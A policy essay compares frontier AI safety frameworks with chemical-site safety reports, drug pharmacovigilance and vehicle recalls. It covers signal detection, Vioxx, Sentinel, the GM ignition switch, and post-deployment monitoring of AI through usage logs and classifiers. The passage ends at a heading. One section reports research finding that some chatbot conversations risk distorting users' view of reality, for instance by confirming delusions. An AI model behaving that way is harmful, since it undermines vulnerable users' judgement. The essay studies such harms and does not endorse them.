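# Product recall and post-market surveillance as precedents for deployed AI models

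## Safety plans for sites and safety rules for products

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety information about a product after it goes on sale. In a recall, owners return units that the maker has already supplied, or someone repairs or disables them. Regulators of medicines, vehicles, aircraft and consumer goods rely on both because testing before sale does not find every hazard. Some defects are too rare to show up in a trial, and others appear only as a product ages or when people use it in ways its maker did not expect.

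Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, face a similar problem, since they may learn of a dangerous fault only after many people have begun to use the model. Yet companies and lawmakers have settled on the frontier safety framework, a document that resembles a chemical plant's safety plan more than it resembles product regulation. Site safety plans and product rules rest on different assumptions about where the hazard is.

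### The safety report of a chemical site

A site safety plan is a document in which a facility's operator sets out the site's hazards and how it controls them. European law on major chemical accidents provides a well-developed example. The current rules are in Directive 2012/18/EU (EU, 2012), or Seveso III, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant had a serious accident in 1976. Britain implements most of the directive through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), in force since June 2015. The competent authority for most sites is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, acting with an environmental agency.

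A site that holds listed dangerous substances above a lower threshold needs a short accident prevention policy. Above a higher threshold, the operator must also write a safety report. HSE's guide for operators, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, sets out what the report contains. The report describes the site and its surroundings, including weather and geology, and gives an inventory of the dangerous substances. It identifies the possible major accidents, with their probability or the conditions under which they might occur. It also covers the measures that prevent those accidents or limit their effects, the management system behind them, and information about the emergency plan. The operator must also identify neighbouring sites that could set off an accident or make one worse.

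*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) require the operator to demonstrate that it has identified the hazards and taken the necessary measures. The operator may not start to build or run a new site until the authority has returned its conclusions. The authority's assessors use a manual, available through HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators*, with separate criteria for process safety, mechanical engineering, human factors, emergency response and other fields. The operator pays for the assessors' time. It must review its safety report at least every five years. It must do so sooner after a major accident, before a change to the plant that could significantly alter the hazard, or when new knowledge, including knowledge from near misses, justifies it. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit operation.

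All of this works because the hazard is at a fixed location. Under the directive, an "establishment" is the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present, and a "major accident" arises from uncontrolled developments in the running of that establishment. The harm may well spread beyond the site, so local authorities prepare emergency plans for the surrounding area. But the source of the harm stays on the site, where the operator can close a valve or run down the stock and an inspector can visit. The directive stops applying when a tanker of the same chemical leaves the site, because EU lawmakers excluded transport outside the site, whether by road, rail, water, air or pipeline.

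### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The AI company Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

A developer's safety framework closely resembles a COMAH report. It typically sets thresholds for a model's capabilities, as the chemical regime does for tonnes of a substance. The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to produce a biological weapon, and tests for them. Instead of accident scenarios, the framework describes "threat models", which are plausible routes from a model to a catastrophe. The equivalent of containment is protecting the weights, the numbers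 learned in training that make up a model, because a thief who copies them can run the model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve safety frameworks then in existence in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, eleven covered weight security, and all twelve included deployment safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The details vary a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, some developers commit to deleting a model's weights and others only to pausing development.

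Safety reports and AI safety frameworks differ most in how they are reviewed. HSE examines a safety report before the plant starts up, whereas AI companies have mostly judged for themselves whether they meet the frameworks they write. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary, and the version of July 2026 was the ninth in under three years. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic publishes risk reports under the policy and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Researchers have also begun to judge frameworks by the standards of older industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on practice in fields such as nuclear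 power, aviation and finance.

Some laws now require these documents. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same core requirements in laws and bills in four other states. In the EU, a developer can sign a code of practice to help show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". Its signatories adopt a framework, notify the EU's AI Office of it, and send the office a report on each model before placing it on the market. By May 2026, OpenAI (2026) had published a second framework alongside its original one to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules.

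Both sets of rules treat model weights like a hazard contained at a site. The Californian duty to describe how a developer secures its weights covers only "unreleased" weights. Under the European code, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces it, signatories protect a model's weights until they delete them securely or make them available for public download. In both cases the duty of containment ends at publication, much as the Seveso duties end at the site gate. That limit is reasonable, since nobody can keep published weights secret, but the hazard remains. The European code does go further than a site plan by committing signatories to monitor their models after release and report serious incidents, duties that a regulator of medicines or cars would recognise.

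### What changes when the hazard is a product

A car with a faulty brake pipe does little harm at the factory, so a better safety plan for the factory would not protect the people who later ride in it. The hazard travels with each car, and by the time the pipe fails, the maker no longer owns the car and may not know who does. Every car has the same design error, but the accidents are scattered, and each can look like bad luck to the people in it.

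AI models share much of this. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed that developers often release models on general platforms, and other companies can then build them into many applications, possibly safety-critical ones. Dangerous capabilities can come to light unexpectedly, so they wanted developers to repeat risk assessments and update safeguards when significant new information arrived after deployment. What a frontier system can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judged the methods for anticipating misuse still immature. A developer cannot try every combination in advance, so some of the evidence has to come from use.

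Product regulators have long collected that kind of evidence and acted on it. Their laws differ, as does how vigorously they apply them, but their work follows the same five basic steps. Two American regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety, illustrate these steps.

1. Report. People who come across a problem tell the maker or the regulator. The FDA (2010) hears of trouble from companies, from its own inspections, from reports of adverse events and from the national public health agency.
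2. Detect. Analysts search the reports for a signal: information suggesting that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not yet proof. Technical experts at NHTSA review every complaint and pass some of them on for further analysis.
3. Decide. Someone with authority judges whether the problem calls for action. NHTSA considers how severe the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and how many vehicles it affects. For the products it regulates, the FDA may request a recall or in some cases order one, though a firm may also start one itself, as FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* explains.
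4. Correct. The maker removes the hazard and tells the people who have the product. Vehicle owners receive a free repair or other remedy through recall campaigns by NHTSA and manufacturers. Companies under the FDA generally notify their direct distributors or customers, and the agency typically posts their announcements on its website.
5. Verify. Someone checks that the remedy has reached the products in question. The FDA reviews a company's corrective actions before it regards a recall as complete. A common measure is the completion rate, the share of recalled units that have actually received the remedy.

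Only the last two steps depend on finding the units. A regulator may detect a defect quickly and decide correctly, but most of the danger can remain if the owners cannot be reached or do not respond.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Everyday speech and some laws blur the differences between correction, withdrawal and recall. A correction removes or reduces a hazard while the product stays in use. For example, if a kettle's handle works loose and spills boiling water, the maker might send out a stronger screw so that people can go on using the kettle. In a withdrawal, the maker stops shipments and shops clear their shelves, which stops further supply but does nothing about the kettles already in people's kitchens. A recall deals with those kettles by having them returned, repaired or disabled. Correction and recall overlap, because repairing a kettle already in someone's kitchen is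 both a correction and part of a recall.

Legal definitions differ from this plain usage, and a single agency sometimes uses more than one. FDA's *What does 'recall' mean?* defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to be in violation of the law, and excludes a "market withdrawal". The agency's background page on recalls mentions only removing a product from the market. A count of "recalls" may therefore include many products that stayed with their owners.

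For an AI model, a correction might be a new filter that blocks dangerous requests, or further training that makes the model refuse them. A withdrawal would mean closing the service to new customers or taking down a download page. A recall would have to deal with access and copies people already have, and what that involves depends on how the developer released the model.

### Three ways to deploy a model

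A hosted model is one that users reach over a network while the developer or its cloud partners keep the weights. In the simplest case, the developer runs the service itself, and users send and receive text through a chatbot or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model.

In a second arrangement, the developer supplies the weights to a known organisation, which runs the model on machines it controls. The organisation may be a cloud company that sells access to its own clients, or a customer, such as a bank or a ministry, that wants to keep its data on its own systems. A person who uses the model through a cloud company may notice no difference, but that company now has to act before any change to the model takes effect.

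An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. People who download it can also modify it and share copies, usually without telling the developer.

| Form of deployment | Who holds the weights | Who sees the usage | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer | The developer, within the limits of its privacy terms | The developer, for all users at once |
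| Run by a customer or cloud partner | The customer or partner, as well as the developer | The customer or partner; the developer sees what the contract or the software lets it see | The customer or partner; the developer may have a contractual right to demand it, or a technical means |
| Open-weight | Everyone who has downloaded a copy | Each holder, for that holder's own copy | Each holder, for that holder's own copy; nobody can do it for all |

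A model on the developer's own service is in one respect easier to recall than a car or kettle, because the developer still has the product and can stop supply and end existing use with a single decision. When a customer or cloud partner has the model, the process is closer to an ordinary recall, in which the maker knows where the units went but relies on others to act. An open-weight model is like a product that buyers can duplicate at almost no cost, with no register of owners. Taking down the original download page is therefore a withdrawal, and existing copies keep running.

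The usefulness of product recall and post-market surveillance as precedents for frontier AI depends on two questions. The first is whether rules that start from reported harm and end in a verified remedy suit frontier AI better than a safety plan written for a site, given that a model can do damage both inside its developer's data centre and far away from it. The second is who can still reach a model once copies have left the developer, and what a regulator can still order when nobody can.

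## How drug regulators detect harm after approval

Pharmacovigilance is the post-market surveillance of medicines, which can work well for nearly everyone and still injure a few people. A single case seldom shows whether a medicine caused the injury, because people also have heart attacks and liver failure for other reasons. Drug regulators have therefore built large systems to collect and sort through weak evidence, whereas some AI developers start with better data.

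### Why trials miss rare harms

Before approval, a company typically tests a new drug on a few thousand people. Suppose the drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. The company would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and a single case would still prove little, since the investigators could attribute it to another cause. If five million people take the drug after approval, it will cause liver failure in about 500 of them.

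Besides being small, trials often leave out very old people, pregnant women and patients with several illnesses, and many end before the effects of long use can appear. The *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), which covers the European Medicines Agency's database of suspected reactions, describes a case from 2025. The agency's safety committee examined reports of elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The European Commission then started a formal review of the vaccine.

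### How a report reaches the regulator

A report begins when a patient, doctor or pharmacist suspects that a medicine has done harm. In the United States, they may tell the FDA or the company, but the law does not require patients or doctors to do so. Once the company learns of a case, it must report it to the FDA by the deadlines in *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

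If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. "Serious" covers death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects and other events that a doctor would judge comparable. "Unexpected" means the drug's current label does not list the event, or lists only a milder or vaguer form of it. The company reports other events every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that.

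The American definition of a reportable event is deliberately broad and covers any harmful event associated with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdose, abuse and the drug's failure to work. The company does not have to establish the cause before it reports, and a report is not an admission that the drug was to blame. Without that protection, a company would have a reason to delay its report while it investigated, which would defeat the purpose of the deadline. A company that fails to keep records or send reports can lose its approval for the drug.

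Each report describes one patient. It gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the drug's dose, treatment dates and lot number, and any other medicines. It also records whether the problem eased when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when they started again. Those two details are often the best evidence from a single case that the drug caused the problem.

European companies report somewhat more. Under the EU's medicines directive of 2001, they must report every serious suspected reaction anywhere in the world within 15 days, even if the label already mentions it, and non-serious reactions in the EU within 90 days. National authorities have the same deadlines for passing on reports from patients and health professionals. All of these reports go into EudraVigilance. New EU legislation will apply in 2028, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*,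 so companies will need to check the details again then.

For many years, the American counterpart was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), as Al-Faruque reported in *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (2026). AEMS combines seven databases, which also cover products such as vaccines, medical devices and tobacco. The FDA had been processing about six million reports a year across them. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

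EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, but these concerned only about 1.13 million individual cases, because a case often produces follow-up reports. Two companies, or a company and a hospital, may also report the same patient separately. EMA staff checked more than 200,000 pairs of suspected duplicates that year.

### Finding a signal in the reports

Because nobody can spot every pattern by reading millions of reports, analysts look for disproportionality, which means that a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. They start by sorting all the reports in the database into four groups.

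| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of reports for the drug by its share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = ad / bc

For rare reactions, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) are nearly the same. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios*, proposed what became the usual test for the PRR. The PRR must be at least 2, with at least three cases and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. For the ROR, analysts commonly require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1, again with a minimum number of cases.

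Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new drug. Twenty of those 1,000 mention liver failure, so a = 20 and b = 980. Among the 99,000 reports on other drugs, 200 mention it, so c = 200 and d = 98,800. Liver failure appears in 2% of the reports on the new drug and about 0.2% of the rest, which gives a PRR of 9.9. The ROR is (20 × 98,800) / (980 × 200), or 10.1.

The standard error of the ROR's natural logarithm is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, which here is 0.237. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm, then converting back, gives an interval of about 6.3 to 16. The drug passes both tests easily. At the rate for other drugs, its 1,000 reports would have included about two cases of liver failure instead of 20.

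### Why a signal is not a risk

Both formulas use only counts of reports, not the number of people who took the drug, so a PRR of 9.9 does not show that the new drug makes liver failure ten times more likely. The PRR would be the same whether 10,000 or ten million people took the drug. Twenty cases would be alarming among 10,000 people, but among ten million they might be fewer than expected without the drug.

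The ratio also changes when reporting habits change. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the drug and doctors begin to report three times as many of its liver cases, with everything else the same. The PRR rises from 9.9 to about 29, even though the drug has harmed no more people. Conversely, a surge of reports about another product can raise the background share of a reaction and hide a real signal, which is called masking. An EMA working group has studied how much reports from the COVID-19 period masked signals.

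Most adverse drug reactions never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers could find with those reported. The median share unreported was 94%, and half of the estimates fell between 82% and 98%. Doctors do not reliably report even dramatic cases. Over six years, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, according to a study cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

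Scaling up the number of reports does not correct for under-reporting, because an analyst does not know what share of cases is missing for this drug in this year. The 20 reports in the example would represent about 110 cases if 82% were missing, about 330 if 94% were missing, and 1,000 if 98% were missing. Under-reporting would not affect the PRR if it were equal across all drugs and reactions, but there is little reason to expect that.

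The FDA warns that an adverse event report does not mean the drug caused the event, and that the data by themselves do not indicate how safe a product is. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* notes that visitors to the agency's dashboard must also acknowledge that the data alone cannot be used to establish event rates or compare them between products.

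Regulators therefore use the statistics to decide what their staff should review. In 2025, EMA and national authorities had more than 14,500 statistical outputs on 2,799 substances to screen. EMA's team reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, about two-thirds of them from EudraVigilance and most of the others from the scientific literature. It closed three-quarters without further action and sent 33 to the safety committee. Member states added 27. By the end of the year, 26 of these 60 signals had led to changes in the information for patients and doctors, and 21 were still under assessment.

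For nearly eight years, until 2025, EMA also ran a pilot in which companies searched EudraVigilance for signals about certain medicines and notified the authorities. They sent 61 notifications, of which 13 were valid and one became a confirmed signal. That is a poor yield, but it does not prove that companies were ignoring signals, since regulators had been screening the same data.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) shows how such a system can miss a very large harm. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. Its main attraction was that it seemed easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs.

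Merck tested that advantage in a trial called VIGOR. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or to naproxen, an older painkiller, and followed them for a median of nine months. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, against four on naproxen. (The original paper left out three of the 20, and the journal's editors published an expression of concern about this in 2005.)

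The result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and without a placebo group, the trial could not show which. Merck favoured the second explanation. In April 2002 the FDA added the findings to the label, and rofecoxib stayed on sale.

Merck's APPROVe trial was designed to test whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) could prevent colon polyps, but it also produced evidence of cardiovascular harm. Researchers gave 2,586 people with a history of polyps either the drug or a placebo for a planned three years. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in 46 people on the drug and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

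By then American doctors had written about 100 million prescriptions for rofecoxib. Graham and colleagues (2005), in *The Lancet*, studied the records of 1.4 million people in a Californian health plan who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers. They estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. This range calls for some caution because they extrapolated it from relative risks to the whole country, but even the lower figure is very large.

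Jüni and colleagues (2004), also in *The Lancet*, combined the randomised trials year by year and concluded that the evidence of heart attack risk was convincing by the end of 2000, nearly four years before the withdrawal. If they were right, regulators needed a better way to act on evidence as much as they needed more evidence.

Spontaneous reports were unlikely to settle whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks. A doctor will suspect a new medicine if a healthy young person's liver fails a week after they start taking it, but has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller when a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, which were already common, so no single case looked unusual. Detecting such a harm requires comparing the drug's users with similar people who did not take it.

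### New powers after Vioxx

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which required the FDA to build an active surveillance system. The agency could now look for harm in records that insurers and health systems already kept, without waiting for reports. After a pilot, it launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016.

In the FDA's Sentinel system, each insurer or health system converts its records to a common format and keeps them behind its own firewall. When the FDA has a question, such as whether people on one blood thinner have more strokes than people on another, it sends these partners a program to run on their data, and they return mostly summary results. Because the records cover everyone in a health plan, including people who took a drug and had no problems, analysts can calculate how often a problem occurs among people taking it. To compare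 drugs, they still have to adjust for differences between the patients who get each one.

The Act also let the FDA require a company to study a drug after approval. Before, it could often only ask. The agency must first judge that adverse event reports and active surveillance will not answer the question. It may require a new clinical trial only if a less burdensome study would not be enough.

The FDA can also require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, for a drug whose benefits justify its use only under certain conditions. Some REMS consist of little more than information for patients, while others restrict who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug. Isotretinoin, an acne medicine that causes severe birth defects, remains on the market but is available only through a programme in which prescribers, pharmacies and patients enrol, and patients who could become pregnant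 take pregnancy tests.

Congress has not given the FDA a general power to order drug recalls. The agency can order recalls of biological products such as vaccines in some circumstances, and since 2018 it has also been able to order recalls of controlled drugs such as opioids. For most other medicines, the company decides, as Merck did when it withdrew Vioxx, though the FDA can ask it to act. The agency can back its request with a public warning, go to court to have stock seized, or begin proceedings to withdraw approval, so companies have good reason to agree.

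### AI developers can count their users

A company that hosts an AI model has logs of how many people used the model, how often, and what it replied. It can use them to calculate how often a given kind of conversation occurs, without waiting for complaints. Drug regulators have wanted comparable data on drugs for decades.

The arithmetic of rare events is the same for AI models as for drug trials. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 26% chance of catching it at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 10,000 such answers daily. A random sample of a million of those conversations would be expected to include about 100 dangerous answers.

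Finding those 100 is harder. A million conversations are too many for people to read, so the developer uses another AI model to classify them. Suppose this classifier catches every dangerous answer and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. It will flag about 1,100 conversations, of which about 1,000 are false alarms. A developer that published the raw count would overstate the number of dangerous answers elevenfold, and one with a less sensitive classifier might miss most of them. Readers can therefore learn little from a published rate unless the company also explains how it checked its classifier.

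Some developers have begun to publish such figures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was more than a million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This percentage is smaller mainly because it counts messages instead of people. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot made someone's distress worse.

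Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to measuring the model's part. They used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could undermine a person's own judgement. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The researchers could assess only the potential for harm, because they could see the conversations but not what people did afterwards.

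In both cases the developer chose what to measure and when to publish it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should request such data themselves, by agreement or by law. They wanted regulators to connect information about where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Their list of data to request includes these four items.

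| Data | What a regulator could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How common a type of AI application is and how fast it is growing | Coarse; a survey may do as well |
| Use by sector of the economy | Whether critical sectors depend heavily on a few models | Commercially sensitive |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | How safeguards fail, and whether people rely on the model too much | Privacy; people who consent may differ from the rest |
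| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard; the figures may help attackers |

The first row supplies the denominator. Incident reports, which the EU's AI Act and some American state laws now require in serious cases, supply mainly numerators, as do public databases of AI incidents. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. They take the rise as a sign that deployment is moving faster than safety work. That may be right, but AI use and press interest in it also grew over those years, and the counts alone cannot show how much each factor contributed.

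### What the logs leave out

An AI developer's usage logs record exposure to the product in detail, but they usually don't record the resulting harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the injury appears in a hospital's records, and if it helps a fraudster, the loss appears in a bank's. The FDA's Sentinel system works because an insurer's records contain both a prescription and a later heart attack. AI developers rarely have records of both use and harm, and linking their logs to health or financial records would raise privacy objections.

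Even when the outcome is known, it is hard to tell whether the product caused it. Many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger, just as many Vioxx patients were already at risk of a heart attack. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that it remains difficult to separate the effects of AI from everything else in a person's life. The developer of a hosted model can release an update to a random half of its users and compare the two groups, a remedy that medicines lack after approval. This works well for detecting changes in the model's replies, but detecting a rise in suicides would take far more people, and data that the developer does not have.

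Williams and Scurrell would adapt pharmacovigilance by setting separate baselines for different age groups. A long session might be healthy engagement for an adult and a sign of dependence in a teenager, and an average over all users would hide the difference. They would also have regulators pool minor signals to detect slow harms before a catastrophe. Evaluators financially independent of the developer would do the monitoring. The proposal fits the Vioxx case, where the harm was a shift across a whole population. However, nobody has yet validated the measures it relies on, and a developer would have to know or guess each user's age, which means collecting more personal information.

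Privacy limits monitoring in other ways too. People tell chatbots things they would tell few others. A company that builds another company's model into its product may also expect that supplier not to read its customers' messages. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) notes that checking individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than checking how a developer trained its model, and finds that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology. A design like Sentinel's could help. A regulator could have several developers run the same analysis on their own logs and send back only totals. The regulator would also need a way to verify that they had run it properly.

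Deliberate misuse is a more serious problem for the comparison with medicines. A patient usually has no reason to hide a bad reaction, but someone using a model to write malicious software will not report that it worked, and may spread the task over several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious. Counts of refused requests and closed accounts include only the misuse that the developer noticed. A rise may reflect more misuse or better detection, and a low count could mean that the company has stopped looking. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. The fifteen count as ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are no more than moderately skilled.

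Models also change much faster than medicines. Rofecoxib was the same molecule from its launch in 1999 to its withdrawal in 2004, so evidence from its first year still applied five years later. A developer may replace a model within months, and may adjust its filters or instructions in between without changing its name. An incident report therefore needs to identify the exact version and settings, much as a drug report gives the lot number. An investigator can then run the same request again to see whether the fault recurs. This is easier than the equivalent test for a drug, which requires the patient to take it again.

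Even when models change quickly, evidence about older ones can remain useful, because successive models often share training methods and data. Drug regulators already reason this way about related products. In 2025, EMA's safety committee examined possible links between a whole class of cancer immunotherapies and a hardening of the skin in a single assessment. An AI regulator could likewise test related models when one version has a fault. Quarterly reporting for three years suits a medicine, but some models will be retired before the second or third report, so the deadlines for AI would have to be shorter.

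### Open-weight models have no common log

The developer's advantage disappears with an open-weight model, because people who run it on their own computers send no data back, and download counts do not show how many of them use it or for what. Stein and colleagues point out that some of this use still passes through cloud companies, which could supply usage figures. The rest is spread across many small operators and private individuals, and collecting data from them at scale would be hard.

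Regulators of open-weight models must therefore rely on spontaneous reports and surveys, and the reports they get are weaker than those the FDA receives. A medicine comes in a labelled packet, so the patient can usually name it. A person harmed by a scam message or a fake video may not know which model produced it, or whether someone had modified that model first. Regulators cannot use such a report in the disproportionality formulas, because they don't know which row of the table it belongs in.

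## How vehicle recalls work and how many vehicles they reach

Every car has a unique identification number, so crash investigators can identify the product involved, and its maker can list the other cars that have the same part. American vehicle regulation relies on this because the government does not approve new car models before they go on sale and depends on recalls to correct faults that appear later. Yet more than a third of recalled cars remain unrepaired over a year after the repair becomes available. Software updates can now reach almost every car within months, but vehicles have kept failing in similar ways after several recent updates.

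### Certification without approval

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA sets minimum standards for equipment such as brakes and seat belts, and each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before manufacture but can order or encourage a recall, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains. The agency also buys vehicles on sale to the public and tests them.

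Makers certify even very unusual vehicles this way. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met every applicable standard. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency began examining the basis for that certification the day service started. Its questions include how far Tesla relied on a judgement that some standards did not apply to the car.

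Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA learns of problems from owners' complaints and from the makers. Congress strengthened reporting by makers with the TREAD Act of 2000, after a series of fatal crashes in which Firestone tyres broke apart, mostly on Ford Explorers. Larger makers must now send NHTSA "early warning" data every quarter, including claims that a vehicle caused a death or injury, and counts of complaints, warranty repairs and reports from dealers. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* explains that no fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation. The agency's defects office, which employs more than 90 people, chooses its cases by risk.

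An investigation can go through several stages. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target time for each.

| Stage | Purpose | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Defect petition | Decide whether to open an investigation that a member of the public has requested | 4 months |
| Preliminary evaluation | Collect information from the maker and judge whether there may be a safety defect | 8 months |
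| Engineering analysis | Test vehicles and study the failures in depth | 18 months |
| Recall query | Check whether an earlier recall covered the right vehicles and whether its remedy works | 8 months |

NHTSA can miss these targets by a wide margin. In 2022 it opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, and it did not close the case until July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

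### From a defect to a free repair

The Safety Act defines a defect as any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. The manufacturer must recall the vehicle if the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. This includes failures caused by misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen, such as overloading, but not failures caused by ordinary wear. How many failures are "significant" depends partly on how important the part is to the vehicle's safety.

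A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. It then has 60 days to write to the owners by first-class mail and offer a free remedy. If the remedy isn't ready, the manufacturer sends an interim notice and writes again when the remedy is available. It reports the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for eight consecutive quarters, and then once a year for three years.

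NHTSA can also order a recall. It must first publish an initial decision that a defect exists and give the maker a chance to respond before it can make a final decision and issue the order. The maker can refuse to comply and contest the order in court, where the government has to prove its case. In May 2023, ARC Automotive refused NHTSA's request to recall 67 million airbag inflators, the devices that fill an airbag with gas. NHTSA issued an initial decision that September, which was only the first formal step toward ordering a recall.

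Automakers and NHTSA usually prefer not to reach the point of a recall order. By recalling vehicles without one, the automaker avoids a public finding against it and keeps some control over the remedy, while NHTSA gets repairs started sooner. Nearly all recalls are therefore formally voluntary, although many follow months of pressure from the agency.

### The GM ignition switch

The five-day deadline is of little use if a company avoids deciding that its vehicles have a defect. General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

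By 2004, GM's engineers were looking into cars that stalled in this way, but the company did not begin its recall until February 2014. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault. A compensation fund set up by GM accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that staff had classed the stalling as a customer convenience issue, and that many did not realise it also disabled the airbags.

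The supplier had begun making a stronger switch in 2006 with a GM engineer's approval, but the part number stayed the same, so investigators who compared older and newer cars could not see why the newer ones failed less often. NHTSA missed the pattern too. Its staff considered opening an investigation into the airbags in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times.

In 2014, GM paid $35 million for reporting the defect late, which was the largest civil penalty NHTSA could impose at the time. The next year it paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. Those penalties may have encouraged other carmakers to report defects sooner, but they came a decade after GM first looked into the defect.

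### How many cars get repaired

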